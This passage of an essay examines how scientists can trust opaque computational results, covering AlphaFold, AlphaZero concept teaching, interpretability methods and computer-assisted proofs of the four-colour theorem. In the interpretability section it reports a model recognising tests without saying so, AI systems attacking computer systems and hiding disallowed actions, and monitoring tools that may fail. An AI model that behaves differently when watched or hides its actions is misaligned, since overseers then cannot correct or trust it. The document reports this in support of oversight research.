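AlphaFold 2 also left out ligands, the smaller molecules, including many drugs, that attach to proteins. AlphaFold 3 predicts where they go. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) quotes an analysis by He and colleagues (2025) of 74 structures of G-protein-coupled receptors, proteins in the cell membrane that many drugs act on. AlphaFold 3 captured the overall shape of the receptors, but its placement of the ligands was "highly variable and often inaccurate". One likely reason is that thousands of evolutionarily related sequences give clues to a receptor's shape, but nothing comparable exists for a new drug. A biologist who judged these predictions by the overall shape would have wrongly trusted the ligand placements, which drug designers need.

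### Whether a neural network is an instrument

The philosopher Sandra Mitchell thinks scientists should judge neural networks by the standards they already apply to instruments. *Instrumental Perspectivism* (Mitchell 2019) compares neural networks with nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy, a way of measuring protein structures. Like an MRI scanner, an NMR machine uses a magnetic field and radio pulses to draw signals from hydrogen atoms. The signals depend slightly on which other atoms are nearby, so a chemist can work out distances and angles within a dissolved protein from them.

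Mitchell says people trust NMR, even though nobody can directly perceive what it measures, because they have a theory of how it works, other laboratories can repeat the results, and different methods give the same answer. In 1941 physicists reported NMR signals from water that could not be repeated reliably, and success came only in 1946. In 1970 Kurt Wüthrich showed that NMR on dissolved protein and X-rays on crystals could give similar structures, which was a turning point for proteins. Mitchell argues that people can assess a neural network in the same way, by asking whether its learning method suits the problem and whether its results are stable.

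She wrote this before AlphaFold 2. It does well by her standard of convergence, because CASP compares its predictions with measurements made by entirely different means. It does less well by another of her standards. She says NMR can test rival ideas about a protein's shape because the theory behind it is about atomic nuclei in general and does not depend on that shape. AlphaFold was trained on known protein shapes, so its predictions are likely to be biased towards similar ones. Agreement between AlphaFold and another network trained on the same archive would also be weak evidence, because both could have learned the same bias.

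Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, denies that trust in a neural network has the same basis as trust in an instrument. He distinguishes two kinds of instrument. With a Geiger counter or a thermometer, a physical process connects the reading to the thing measured. People can rely on such a process before they understand it, as alchemists relied on litmus to detect acids. With a computer simulation, people rely on mathematical principles that they chose and can defend. A neural network has neither basis, because it is a mathematical function and nobody knows what principles it has learned or where they stop applying.

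If a change in the surrounding solution altered a protein's shape, an NMR machine could detect the difference. AlphaFold would predict the same shape as before, because its only inputs are sequences and perhaps some previously solved structures. Jumper and colleagues say it produces the structure most likely to appear in the archive of solved structures, so its output is more like a very good forecast than a measurement.

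Duede thinks a good track record is not enough by itself to justify trusting a neural network. Engineers usually test a network on examples from the same source as its training data. Networks that do equally well on that test can behave very differently in use, and unusual cases may be much more common in the world than in the test. Duede also rejects the comparison with a human expert, because other experts can examine a human expert's reasons. He still thinks scientists can be justified in trusting neural networks, but he thinks philosophers need a new account of why. Defenders of computational reliabilism, the view that evidence of a program's reliability justifies accepting it, would have to address his worry about unusual cases.

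CASP addresses part of this worry because other people choose the test proteins after the network has been trained. Researchers have also found some of AlphaFold's limits by experiment, without reading the network's parameters. Its accuracy drops substantially when fewer than about 30 related sequences are available, and it is weak on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with different proteins. But Duede is right that AlphaFold may have other limits that no test has yet revealed.

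Duede says opacity does no harm where scientists can verify the result independently, but becomes a problem when they treat the output as an established claim. Terwilliger and colleagues reach a similar position from laboratory work, and recommend treating AlphaFold's predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses". A biologist might use a prediction to guess which residue holds a drug in place, then change that residue and test whether the drug still binds. If it does, the guess was probably wrong, even if the confidence score was high.

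### Control through the choices people make

Humphreys argued that computers push people away from the centre of science. Ratti (2026) replies in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* by setting two conditions, both matters of degree, for what he calls epistemic control. What a tool does must conform to the standards of the scientists who use it, and at least some of them must be able to trace how it reached its result.

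Ratti accepts that opacity reduces control, but only for some purposes. Cancer biologists cannot extract an explanation of how a tumour develops from a large neural network, but they can use the network to sort tumours into types because they can check the results against clinical and laboratory measurements. He adds that people decide what data to collect and what counts as good performance. For example, the builders of a tumour classifier must decide whether missed cancers or false alarms are worse.

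DeepMind's researchers made many such decisions about AlphaFold, including which structures to train on and which errors to penalise most, and so influenced what kind of mistakes it makes. But these decisions are a poor substitute for checking, since someone can make them all sensibly and still be unable to tell whether a particular side chain is in the right place. Ratti's first argument is stronger because it relies on comparing the output with something outside the network.

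He also concedes that networks can in turn influence scientists' goals. Networks are good at prediction and classification, so scientists who adopt them may drift towards those goals and away from explanation. This could happen with proteins, because AlphaFold predicts the final shape without explaining how the chain folds into it. Researchers with millions of final shapes to study may put less effort into explaining the folding.

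### More predictions than anyone can test

By 2021, structures from experiments covered only 17% of the residues in human proteins (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, 2021). AlphaFold's public database grew to 200 million predictions, about 2,000 for each of the 100,000 proteins that Jumper and colleagues counted as measured. A newer program, ESMFold2, has produced another atlas that vastly enlarges the total (Callaway and Naddaf, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, 2026). Mo asks which predictions anyone will validate when they so outnumber experiments. She proposes that computers check everything for consistency, that people inspect random samples and anything suspicious, and that only high-stakes claims get a full review.

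Measuring 400 proteins chosen at random would give a good estimate of what share of AlphaFold's predictions are badly wrong. If the true share were 10%, the estimate would usually be within about three percentage points of it, whether the database held one million predictions or 200 million. But laboratories study proteins that interest them and that their methods can measure, so the proteins they measure are not a random sample.

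In the sample that Terwilliger and colleagues used, 86% of residues had scores above 90, compared with 36% in AlphaFold's predictions for all human proteins. Another 42% of the human residues scored below 70. If the error rates in the table above apply to both groups, about 13% of residues in the sample and over 40% of those in human proteins would be off by more than 2 Å. The second figure exaggerates the problem, because many low-scoring stretches have no fixed shape in nature and therefore no single correct position. Still, applying the sample's overall error rate to human proteins would greatly underestimate their errors.

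The confidence score makes this correction possible because it lets people apply results from measured proteins to unmeasured ones with similar scores. They have to assume that a score of 85 means the same for a protein nobody has managed to crystallise as for one that crystallised easily. Only new measurements of the difficult proteins can test that assumption.

AlphaFold has made such measurements easier. *AlphaFold two years on* describes how crystallographers use its predictions as the starting guess they need to recover the lost phases, sometimes for structures that every earlier attempt had failed to solve. The measurements are therefore no longer entirely independent of the network they may later test. The danger seems modest when the X-ray data are good, because Terwilliger and colleagues started from AlphaFold's predictions and still found its mistakes. It is greater when the data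 are blurred, because a crystallographer may be tempted to leave the predicted atoms where they are.

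## AlphaZero's chess knowledge taught to grandmasters

Biologists can use AlphaFold's structures without learning anything the network has learned about proteins. Interpretability researchers try to describe in human terms what a neural network has learned or is computing. If they succeed, people can examine the reasons behind a result as well as the result itself, and they may learn something new from a network that does a task better than they can.

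DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. It has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure that uses these suggestions to explore how the game might continue. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that they could predict many human chess concepts from the numbers inside the network, although the network had learned without human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) then looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people do not have, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

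### Finding a concept among the numbers

When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers. The layer that Schut and colleagues mainly used produces 16,384. They represented a concept as a direction, which is a list of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the products gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

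To find directions that nobody had named, the team used AlphaZero's own preferences. In any position, the search settles on one line of play and rejects others. The team assumed that some concept lay behind the choice, and looked for weights that scored the chosen line above a rejected one at every step:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here v is the list of weights, and z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's numbers after t moves of the chosen line and the rejected line. The term ‖v‖₁ adds up the sizes of the weights, ignoring their signs. Keeping it small makes most of the weights zero, so each concept involves only a few of the numbers. (A list of nothing but zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so the program presumably also requires the chosen line to win by some margin.)

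Suppose the network produced only three numbers, (2, 5, 1) for the chosen line and (2, 3, 4) for the rejected one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give the chosen line the higher score, 5 against 3, but so do the weights (0, 0, −1), with −1 against −4. One comparison is not enough to determine which direction is meaningful, so the team compared each chosen line with several rejected lines that branched off at different moves.

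The team first tried this way of finding directions on concepts people had already labelled. On positions held back for testing, the scores were in the right order 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for a set of strategic themes and 76% for concepts taken from Stockfish, another chess program.

### Keeping what is new and teachable

The search for new concepts used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was only 75 points higher on the Elo chess rating scale, which corresponds to an expected score of about 61% against the weaker one. Because the gap was so small, the differences between them probably arose late in training.

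Most of the directions found in this way were useless, often because they applied to a single position. To filter them, the team tried to teach each one to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than a fifth of the concept's example positions. They trained this weaker network on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. In the journal version of the study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) report that 50 passes through a small set of examples brought the weaker network to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped it much less.

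For the second filter, the team ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. They measured how well they could reconstruct each concept's direction from the main patterns of activity in each set, and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed another 27.1% and left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

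The second filter can show that a direction fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but it cannot rule out that a human once had the idea. Schut and colleagues accept that a complicated new concept may be closely related to familiar ones, such as giving up a piece for a lasting advantage. They think it can still be new in the kinds of position where it applies.

### Before and after the lesson

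The four grandmasters, thanked by name in the preprint, were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had co-authored the 2022 study, so at least one of the four already knew something about AlphaZero's ideas.

Each player worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles for each concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

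| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The journal version gives a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which looks too small. With eight improvements, two declines and a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error must be at least about 0.3, however evenly the gains were spread. The average gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the published figure.

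The evidence that the four grandmasters improved is moderate. If each had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would have improved by chance one time in sixteen.

It is harder to say why they improved, because the study had no control group. A player who has just seen a dozen surprising solutions may learn to distrust the natural move, and so do better on any puzzle of this kind. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that players at this level look for non-obvious moves anyway. A control group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same final test. The team did make this comparison with the student network, and found that examples of one concept also improved its play in random positions, though by less, so some of the grandmasters' improvement was probably general too.

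The team assigned puzzles to the first and last rounds at random, which prevents deliberate bias. But each round had only four puzzles per concept, so one set could easily have been harder than the other. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, which seems right.

### Whether the players grasped the concepts

The players also wrote down their thoughts, and some of these comments go beyond naming a better move. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which tempts Black to drive it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king weaker. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, but would be lost if the pawn were not on h6.

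After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster explained that the pawn on h6 would also give White's pawns a target, a reason that could help in other positions. On the puzzles for this concept, the same player went from none correct out of four to two.

Other comments show that counting matching moves is a poor measure of understanding. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in the first round but missed the quiet queen move that made the plan work, and later failed a new puzzle on the same concept. In the last round, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, which counted as a mistake.

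The team also cannot say exactly what the concepts are. They describe one as roughly about manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and concede that readers may not see what the examples of another have in common. The study gives good evidence that the players understood particular plans once they had seen them, but much weaker evidence that they grasped a single idea connecting the four puzzles in each set. Asking the players to sort a mix of puzzles from several concepts would have tested this more directly.

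### A possible marker for Alzheimer's disease

In the chess study, AlphaZero supplied both the knowledge taught to the grandmasters and the answers used to grade them. Biologists can test what they learn from a network against evidence from outside it. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes an attempt to do so. Goodfire, an interpretability company, examined Pleiades, a network with seven billion adjustable numbers. Another company, Prima Mente, had trained it on human DNA, including the attached methyl groups, which are chemical tags that affect which genes are active. With a classifier added, Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in a person's blood.

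Earlier research had linked the disease to patterns of methylation, so Goodfire expected those patterns to matter most. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the diagnostic model's activity into features, and traced which features influenced the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the model's performance, and all nine closely tracked the length of the DNA fragments.

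Goodfire then built a simple formula from fragment lengths alone, without using Pleiades. The researchers started with 2,478 possible measurements from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. They repeatedly drew random samples of these people and kept the 11 measurements that were useful in at least 90% of the samples. They tested the formula on 25 people from a different study and built similar formulas from markers that earlier researchers had proposed.

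The table gives each formula's AUROC, the probability that the formula scores a randomly chosen patient higher than a randomly chosen person without the disease. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Measurements used | AUROC on the 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
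| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The combined formula scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, so it does not seem to respond to brain disease in general.

With only 25 people, the intervals are wide and overlap substantially. Fragment length probably carries some information about the disease, but the test cannot establish that it is a better marker than methylation. Goodfire also warns that fragment length may reflect how researchers collected the data rather than the disease. The new group differed from the first in age and method of diagnosis, and possibly in how laboratories handled the blood, so a quirk of the first study is less likely to explain the result. Goodfire says tests on larger groups are under way.

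Testing fragment lengths on new people would be just as informative if Goodfire had misread Pleiades, because the test measures whether the lengths separate patients from healthy people, whatever the nine features really represent. Goodfire calls this use of interpretability "hypothesis triage". Researchers use the network to choose which of many possible signals to test first, then test those signals in blood samples.

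### Plausible explanations of random networks

Someone who wants to know why a network produced a particular result has no such protection. They depend on the explanation being faithful, meaning that it describes what the network computes. An explanation can seem plausible to the reader without being faithful, and it may then make people more confident in a wrong answer. The same risk arises when AI systems explain their answers to human judges.

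*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) compares the problem to a famous demonstration in brain imaging. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels in the fish's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately left out the correction for running many tests.

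The equivalent of the salmon is an untrained network, whose internal numbers are still random. It has learned nothing that a method could explain, yet Méloux and colleagues report that several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of such networks. This is a known-answer test like the one Eklund's team ran on resting brains, and it is open to the same objection, that the data are not quite empty. Even a random network passes on information about its input, so a researcher might correctly read from its activity where the bishops are on a chessboard, but that would be a fact about the position rather than about anything the network had learned.

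Méloux and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report how uncertain it is, and test it against other accounts of what the network might be computing. Sometimes several accounts will fit the same evidence equally well, as the two sets of weights did in the three-number example above.

### Changing the concept inside the network

Researchers may be able to read a concept from a network's activity even if the network does not use it. To test whether the network uses the concept, they can change the activity thought to represent it and see whether the output changes as expected. Hacking's microscopist ran a similar test when she pushed a needle through a cell wall to see whether it gave way.

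Schut and colleagues used strategic themes that chess players already recognise, such as making use of a vacant square. Each theme had 100 positions with a list of good moves. The team altered the network's activity z by pushing it in the direction v of the theme:

new z = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖ / ‖v‖)v

The fraction ‖z‖ / ‖v‖ scales the direction to the same length as the original activity. The number α sets how much of the original activity the team replaced, and β sets the strength of the push. The best value of β was 0.01. With that β and an α of 0.1, for example, the new activity is 90% of the original plus a push a thousandth as long as the original.

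After this change, AlphaZero chose moves from the list more often. The increase was larger for directions that had been better at recognising their theme in unseen positions. This is better evidence than recognition alone, because it connects the direction to the moves AlphaZero selects.

The experiment still leaves room for doubt because the formula shrinks the original activity as well as adding the push. A useful control would shrink the activity equally but push in a random direction. The experiment also used familiar human themes, so it supports the general method more than any of the 13 concepts in the grandmasters' lessons. Méloux and colleagues include causal analyses among the methods that can give plausible explanations of random networks, so an intervention needs controls as much as any other test.

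### Translating internal activity into text

Most people can't interpret a list of weights, so Schut and colleagues taught with examples. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, have tried to get descriptions in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the language model they want to study. One copy learns to turn the numbers that make up the model's internal activity at some point into a written description, and the other learns to recover those numbers from the description alone. The training rewards both copies more when the recovered numbers are closer to the originals.

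A description must contain information about the activity to allow a good reconstruction, but the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. In principle, the two copies could come to use words as a private code, or include false statements that help with the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions read as plausible accounts and became more informative during training, for example about a user's occupation when the conversation gave clues to it.

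The team used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Some descriptions indicated that the model registered a situation as a test without mentioning this in its written output. The researchers confirmed such findings by other means, such as other interpretability methods and changes to the prompt. They also ran a known-answer test, in which AI agents investigated a model trained to misbehave. Agents with the descriptions did better than agents without them.

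*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to want to understand a network completely, by breaking it into parts that people could interpret and describing how the parts work together. Over the past year the team has moved from this more ambitious aim to work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

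Some researchers still hope for complete explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence that single neurons mix unrelated concepts, such as a well-known neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one early image network were easy to interpret, but at least 99% were after ordinary design improvements that left the network's size and training data unchanged. This is encouraging, but a complete explanation would also have to show how billions of connections produce an answer.

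Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. People have mostly monitored language models by reading their output, including the reasoning they write before answering. This works less well as models solve more problems without writing down the steps, which Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 could do much better than earlier Claude models. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions that their instructions did not allow. Investigators want to know what led to such behaviour, and they may not be able to learn this from the model's own account.

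Lindsey thinks it is more urgent to improve, test and use tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly, because reading its output may reveal less in future. It is still unclear how far people can trust such tools. *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that many monitoring techniques are new, and that people do not yet have a good understanding of how effective they are or where they fail. For now, a translation of internal activity into text is most useful as a lead that investigators confirm by other means, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with Claude Opus 4.6.

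## The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

A mathematical proof, unlike most explanations of neural networks, is meant to be complete, so that anyone with enough training and patience can confirm a theorem by following its proof from beginning to end. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken at the University of Illinois proved the four-colour conjecture with a calculation that nobody could follow in this way.

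The four-colour theorem, once a conjecture, states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries always have different colours. Thomas's *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* includes two conditions that make this precise. Each country must be in one piece, and two countries count as neighbours only if they share a stretch of border rather than a single point. Without the second condition, a map divided like a pie would need as many colours as it had slices.

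### An unavoidable set of reducible configurations

Appel and Haken followed a plan that goes back to Alfred Kempe, a barrister who published a mistaken proof in 1879. Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with the fewest countries, so four colours are enough for any map with fewer. If this smallest counterexample would have to contain something it cannot contain, it does not exist and the theorem is true.

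Kempe showed that he only had to consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at every corner. In such a map with F countries, counting the outside as one, a country has 6 − 12/F sides on average, so at least one has five neighbours or fewer. If it has three, rubbing out one of its borders leaves a map with one country fewer, so four colours are enough for that map. When the border is put back, the three neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for the country in the middle. Four neighbours may use all four colours, but Kempe could always free one by swapping two colours in part of the map. With five neighbours he needed two swaps, and in 1890 Percy Heawood showed that one swap could spoil the other.

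Mathematicians call a group of countries, or configuration, reducible if a smallest counterexample cannot contain it. They call a set of configurations unavoidable if every map that could be a smallest counterexample contains at least one of them. Finding an unavoidable set in which every configuration is reducible proves the theorem.

Heinrich Heesch, a German mathematician, devised a method, now called discharging, for finding unavoidable sets. Wilson illustrates it with a small example in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*. Each country with k neighbours gets a charge of 6 − k. Kempe had dealt with countries that have fewer than five neighbours, so only those with exactly five, the pentagons, start with a positive charge. The charges on the whole map always add up to 12.

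Each pentagon now gives a fifth of a unit to every neighbour that has seven or more neighbours. Suppose that no pentagon touches another pentagon or a hexagon. Each pentagon then gives away its whole charge, and the hexagons stay at zero. A country with seven neighbours starts at −1 and would need six pentagons around it to become positive, but two of those pentagons would touch. A country with eight starts at −2 and receives at most 8/5, so it stays negative, and larger countries end up even further below zero. No country then has a positive charge, which is impossible because the total is still 12. So every such map contains either two touching pentagons or a pentagon touching a hexagon.

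Neither of these pairs has been shown to be reducible, so the example does not prove the theorem. Appel and Haken needed 487 rules for moving charge to reach a set of configurations that did.

To test whether a configuration is reducible, a computer goes through the possible colourings of the ring of countries around it. In 1913 George Birkhoff did this by hand for a diamond of four pentagons with six countries around it. This ring has 31 essentially different colourings. Sixteen extend to the diamond directly, and Kempe's swaps turn each of the other 15 into one that does. The number of colourings roughly triples with each country added to the ring, reaching 199,291 for a ring of 14.

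### What the computer did and who checked it

Appel and Haken finished their proof in June 1976, after 1,200 hours on three computers. They analysed about 10,000 parts of maps by hand to show that their set was unavoidable, and used the computers to test more than 2,000 configurations. The published proof relies on 1,482 of these. Wilson reports their estimate that a person working 40 hours a week would need about five years to check the computer's output for one of the harder configurations.

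If the program could not show within a set time that a configuration was reducible, Appel and Haken dropped it and found others to replace it. This made the proof robust against isolated mistakes, since one bad configuration would not invalidate the rest. It did not protect against a fault that made the program accept configurations it should have rejected.

The referees therefore checked the discharging half of the proof from Appel and Haken's complete notes, and tested the reducibility results by running an independent program. This was a much better check than rerunning the original program because, as Gonthier points out in *Formal Proof*, repeated runs of the same code cannot reveal a programmer's mistake, which is the most common cause of "computer" errors.

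The part of the four-colour proof done by hand contained many mistakes, though many mathematicians worried about the computer. Appel's daughter Laurel spent a month checking 700 pages of the handwork and found about 800 errors, most of them typing errors. She corrected all but 50 herself, and the rest took five days to repair. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) repeats Appel's recollection that, at an early talk on the proof, listeners over 40 could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under 40 could not trust 700 pages of hand calculation.

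### Whether the theorem became an experimental result

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the four-colour theorem would change what mathematicians mean by a proof. According to Secco and Pereira, he thought that a traditional proof convinces mathematicians, can in principle be written in a formal language, and is surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it and verify it. He accepted that Appel and Haken's proof convinces people and could be formalised, but nobody can survey it. Mathematicians instead rely on computers, which they trust because of experience with machines. Tymoczko concluded that the four-colour theorem was the first theorem known a posteriori, through observation or experiment, rather than a priori, by reasoning alone.

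He compared computers to Simon, an imaginary mathematical genius on Mars. Other Martians accept certain statements as true because Simon says they are. Bondecka-Krzykowska (2004), in *The four-color theorem and its consequences for the philosophy of mathematics*, replies that mathematicians do not have to treat a computer as an authority. They can read the program, run it on other machines, and write a different program for the same problem. This seems right, and the referees had already done some of this checking. But the reply answers the objection about blind trust better than the objection that the evidence is partly experimental, because comparing the results of two programs is itself a kind of experiment.

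Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko used "survey" sometimes to mean taking in a proof as a whole and sometimes to mean checking it step by step. Mathematicians can understand why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations would prove the theorem, but they cannot confirm by hand that all 1,482 configurations are reducible.

Some of Tymoczko's critics denied that anything important had changed. Paul Teller argued that Tymoczko had confused a proof with checking it. In Teller's view, a calculation without mistakes is a proof in the old sense even if nobody can follow it, just as a good mathematician's difficult proof is still a proof when other people cannot follow it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that calculation has an empirical side but said this is equally true of calculation with a pencil. Swart (1980) argued that all mathematical truths are a priori, however people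 arrive at them.

Long human proofs also depend on more than a person can see at once. A mathematician on page 40 relies on her memory of having proved a lemma on page 10, and she may rely on a colleague's word for a theorem she has never checked. The philosopher Tyler Burge argued in 1993 that none of this makes her knowledge empirical. She relies on her memory, but her argument does not include the premise that her memory is reliable. If it needed that premise, no reasoning that takes time could be a priori. Burge thought the same about many beliefs that people accept from others, and he later extended the account to computer-aided proofs, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*. On this view, Appel and Haken's computer carried out their own reasoning for them, but faster. They had tested that it could do so, but those tests were not part of the justification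 for the theorem. They could still lose their right to believe the result, for instance if they learned that the machine had been faulty.

Christensen and Kornblith (1997), in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, attack the account of testimony and memory on which this depends. They imagine Ben learning the time from Mary, and compare this with learning it from a clock. In both cases he perceives a sign that represents the time and believes it without consciously reasoning about its reliability. If his belief is a priori when Mary tells him, it is hard to see why it isn't when he reads the clock. The same would then apply to beliefs based on thermometers, and even to a biologist's beliefs about a virus based on an electron microscope image. They also point out that human memory reconstructs records, rather than simply storing them, with the help of a person's other beliefs,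 many of which came from the senses.

Their comparison seems to count even more against computers than against people, because reading a printout is much like reading a clock face. But if they are also right about memory, many long human proofs are partly empirical too, and the four-colour theorem was not the first theorem with such a proof. Burge's view and theirs therefore both undermine Tymoczko's sharp contrast between this theorem and earlier ones, though for opposite reasons.

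The label "a priori" is also a poor guide to how likely a mistake is. The logician Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the theorem only a posteriori, but he thought that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's. Checkers need to know which mistakes are likely and whether anyone has looked for them. Burge's argument is still useful because it applies only where people understand the method the computer carries out. Appel and Haken could say what their program was doing with each configuration. A neural network trained to recognise reducible configurations might give the same answers, but nobody could describe it as carrying out their reasoning.

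The proof also failed to satisfy people who wanted to know *why* four colours are enough. Wilson quotes the mathematician Ian Stewart, who complained that the answer looks like "a kind of monstrous coincidence". Better checking could not answer this complaint. Beisbart's super-scientist likewise has verified every step of a simulation without understanding its outcome.

### A smaller proof of the same kind

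In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check Appel and Haken's proof and gave up after a week. They worried less about the computer than about the discharging done by hand, which nobody had independently checked in full. One referee, Jean Mayer, had gone through it carefully, but he had worked with Appel to do so. The four then spent a year finding their own proof by the same strategy. They used a computer for both halves, and anyone could rerun the whole calculation on a home computer in a few hours.

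Wilson compares these two proofs with one that John Steinberger found in 2008, which uses only the simplest test of reducibility:

| Proof | Configurations | Rules for moving charge | Largest ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and Haken | 1,482 | 487 | 14 |
| Robertson and colleagues | 633 | 32 | 14 |
| Steinberger | 2,832 | 42 | 16 |

The three proofs use different sets of configurations and different rules, so an error in one list would not affect the others. They share the general argument that an unavoidable set of reducible configurations proves the theorem. An error in that argument would undermine all three, but it is short enough for people to read, and many have. The remaining worry was that the programs might not do what their authors believed.

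### How a proof assistant works

*Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986) had already proposed using the computer more as a remedy. It recommended that people write a program, prove that the theorem is true if the program outputs "yes", and have a proof-checking program check that proof too. Such proof-checking software is called a proof assistant. Harrison (2008) describes a formal proof as one written in a precise artificial language that allows only a fixed set of steps, so that a machine can verify it.

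Here is a very short formal proof in the language of Lean, a popular proof assistant:

`theorem small (A B C : Prop) (f : A → B) (g : B → C) (x : A) : C := g (f x)`

Everything before the sign `:=` is the formal statement. In it, A, B and C are propositions, f is a proof of "if A then B", g is a proof of "if B then C", and x is a proof of A. From these the author promises a proof of C. For example, A could be "this map contains one of the 633 configurations", B "this map contains something reducible" and C "this map is not a smallest counterexample".

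The proof is the expression `g (f x)`. The computer checks it from the inside out. Since f turns a proof of A into a proof of B, and x is a proof of A, `f x` proves B. Since g turns a proof of B into a proof of C, `g (f x)` proves C. The computer would have rejected `g x`, because g needs a proof of B and x is a proof of A. A long formal proof consists of many steps as simple as this one.

The kernel is the part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects each step. Other parts may search for proofs or fill in details, but the kernel must check whatever they produce. A bug in a search program can waste people's time, but it cannot turn a false statement into a theorem if the kernel works properly. Designers therefore keep the kernel small enough for people to study. *How to Trust A Mathematical Proof* reports that the kernel of one assistant, HOL Light, has fewer than 500 lines, and that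 its creator, John Harrison, has also checked its code with other proof checkers. Even a small kernel may contain a fault, so a proof can also be stored and given to a separately written checker.

People also have to accept the rules the kernel enforces. Most mathematicians learn set theory as the foundation of their subject, while Lean and some other assistants use type theory. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner, who showed how to translate each system into a version of the other. Someone who trusts set theory, with some extra axioms about very large sets, therefore has little more to accept.

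### Gonthier's formal proof

Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, started in 2000 by proving that part of Robertson and colleagues' program was correct. But he still didn't know whether he had correctly described what the program was supposed to do. The only way to find out was to formalise the whole proof of the theorem and check that its parts fitted together. He completed this in 2005 with the proof assistant Coq. Wilson says the formal proof is about 60,000 lines long.

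Gonthier could not have written out every colouring as a separate logical step, so he used Coq's ability to calculate. Coq can prove that 2 + 2 = 4 by working out 2 + 2 from the definition of addition, which reduces the statement to 4 = 4, without a separate argument about numbers. Gonthier wrote a program to test configurations and proved one general theorem about it, that whenever the program returns "true", the configuration is reducible. For each of the 633 configurations, he then only had to apply this theorem and let Coq run the program. One of these proofs covers 20 million cases in a few lines.

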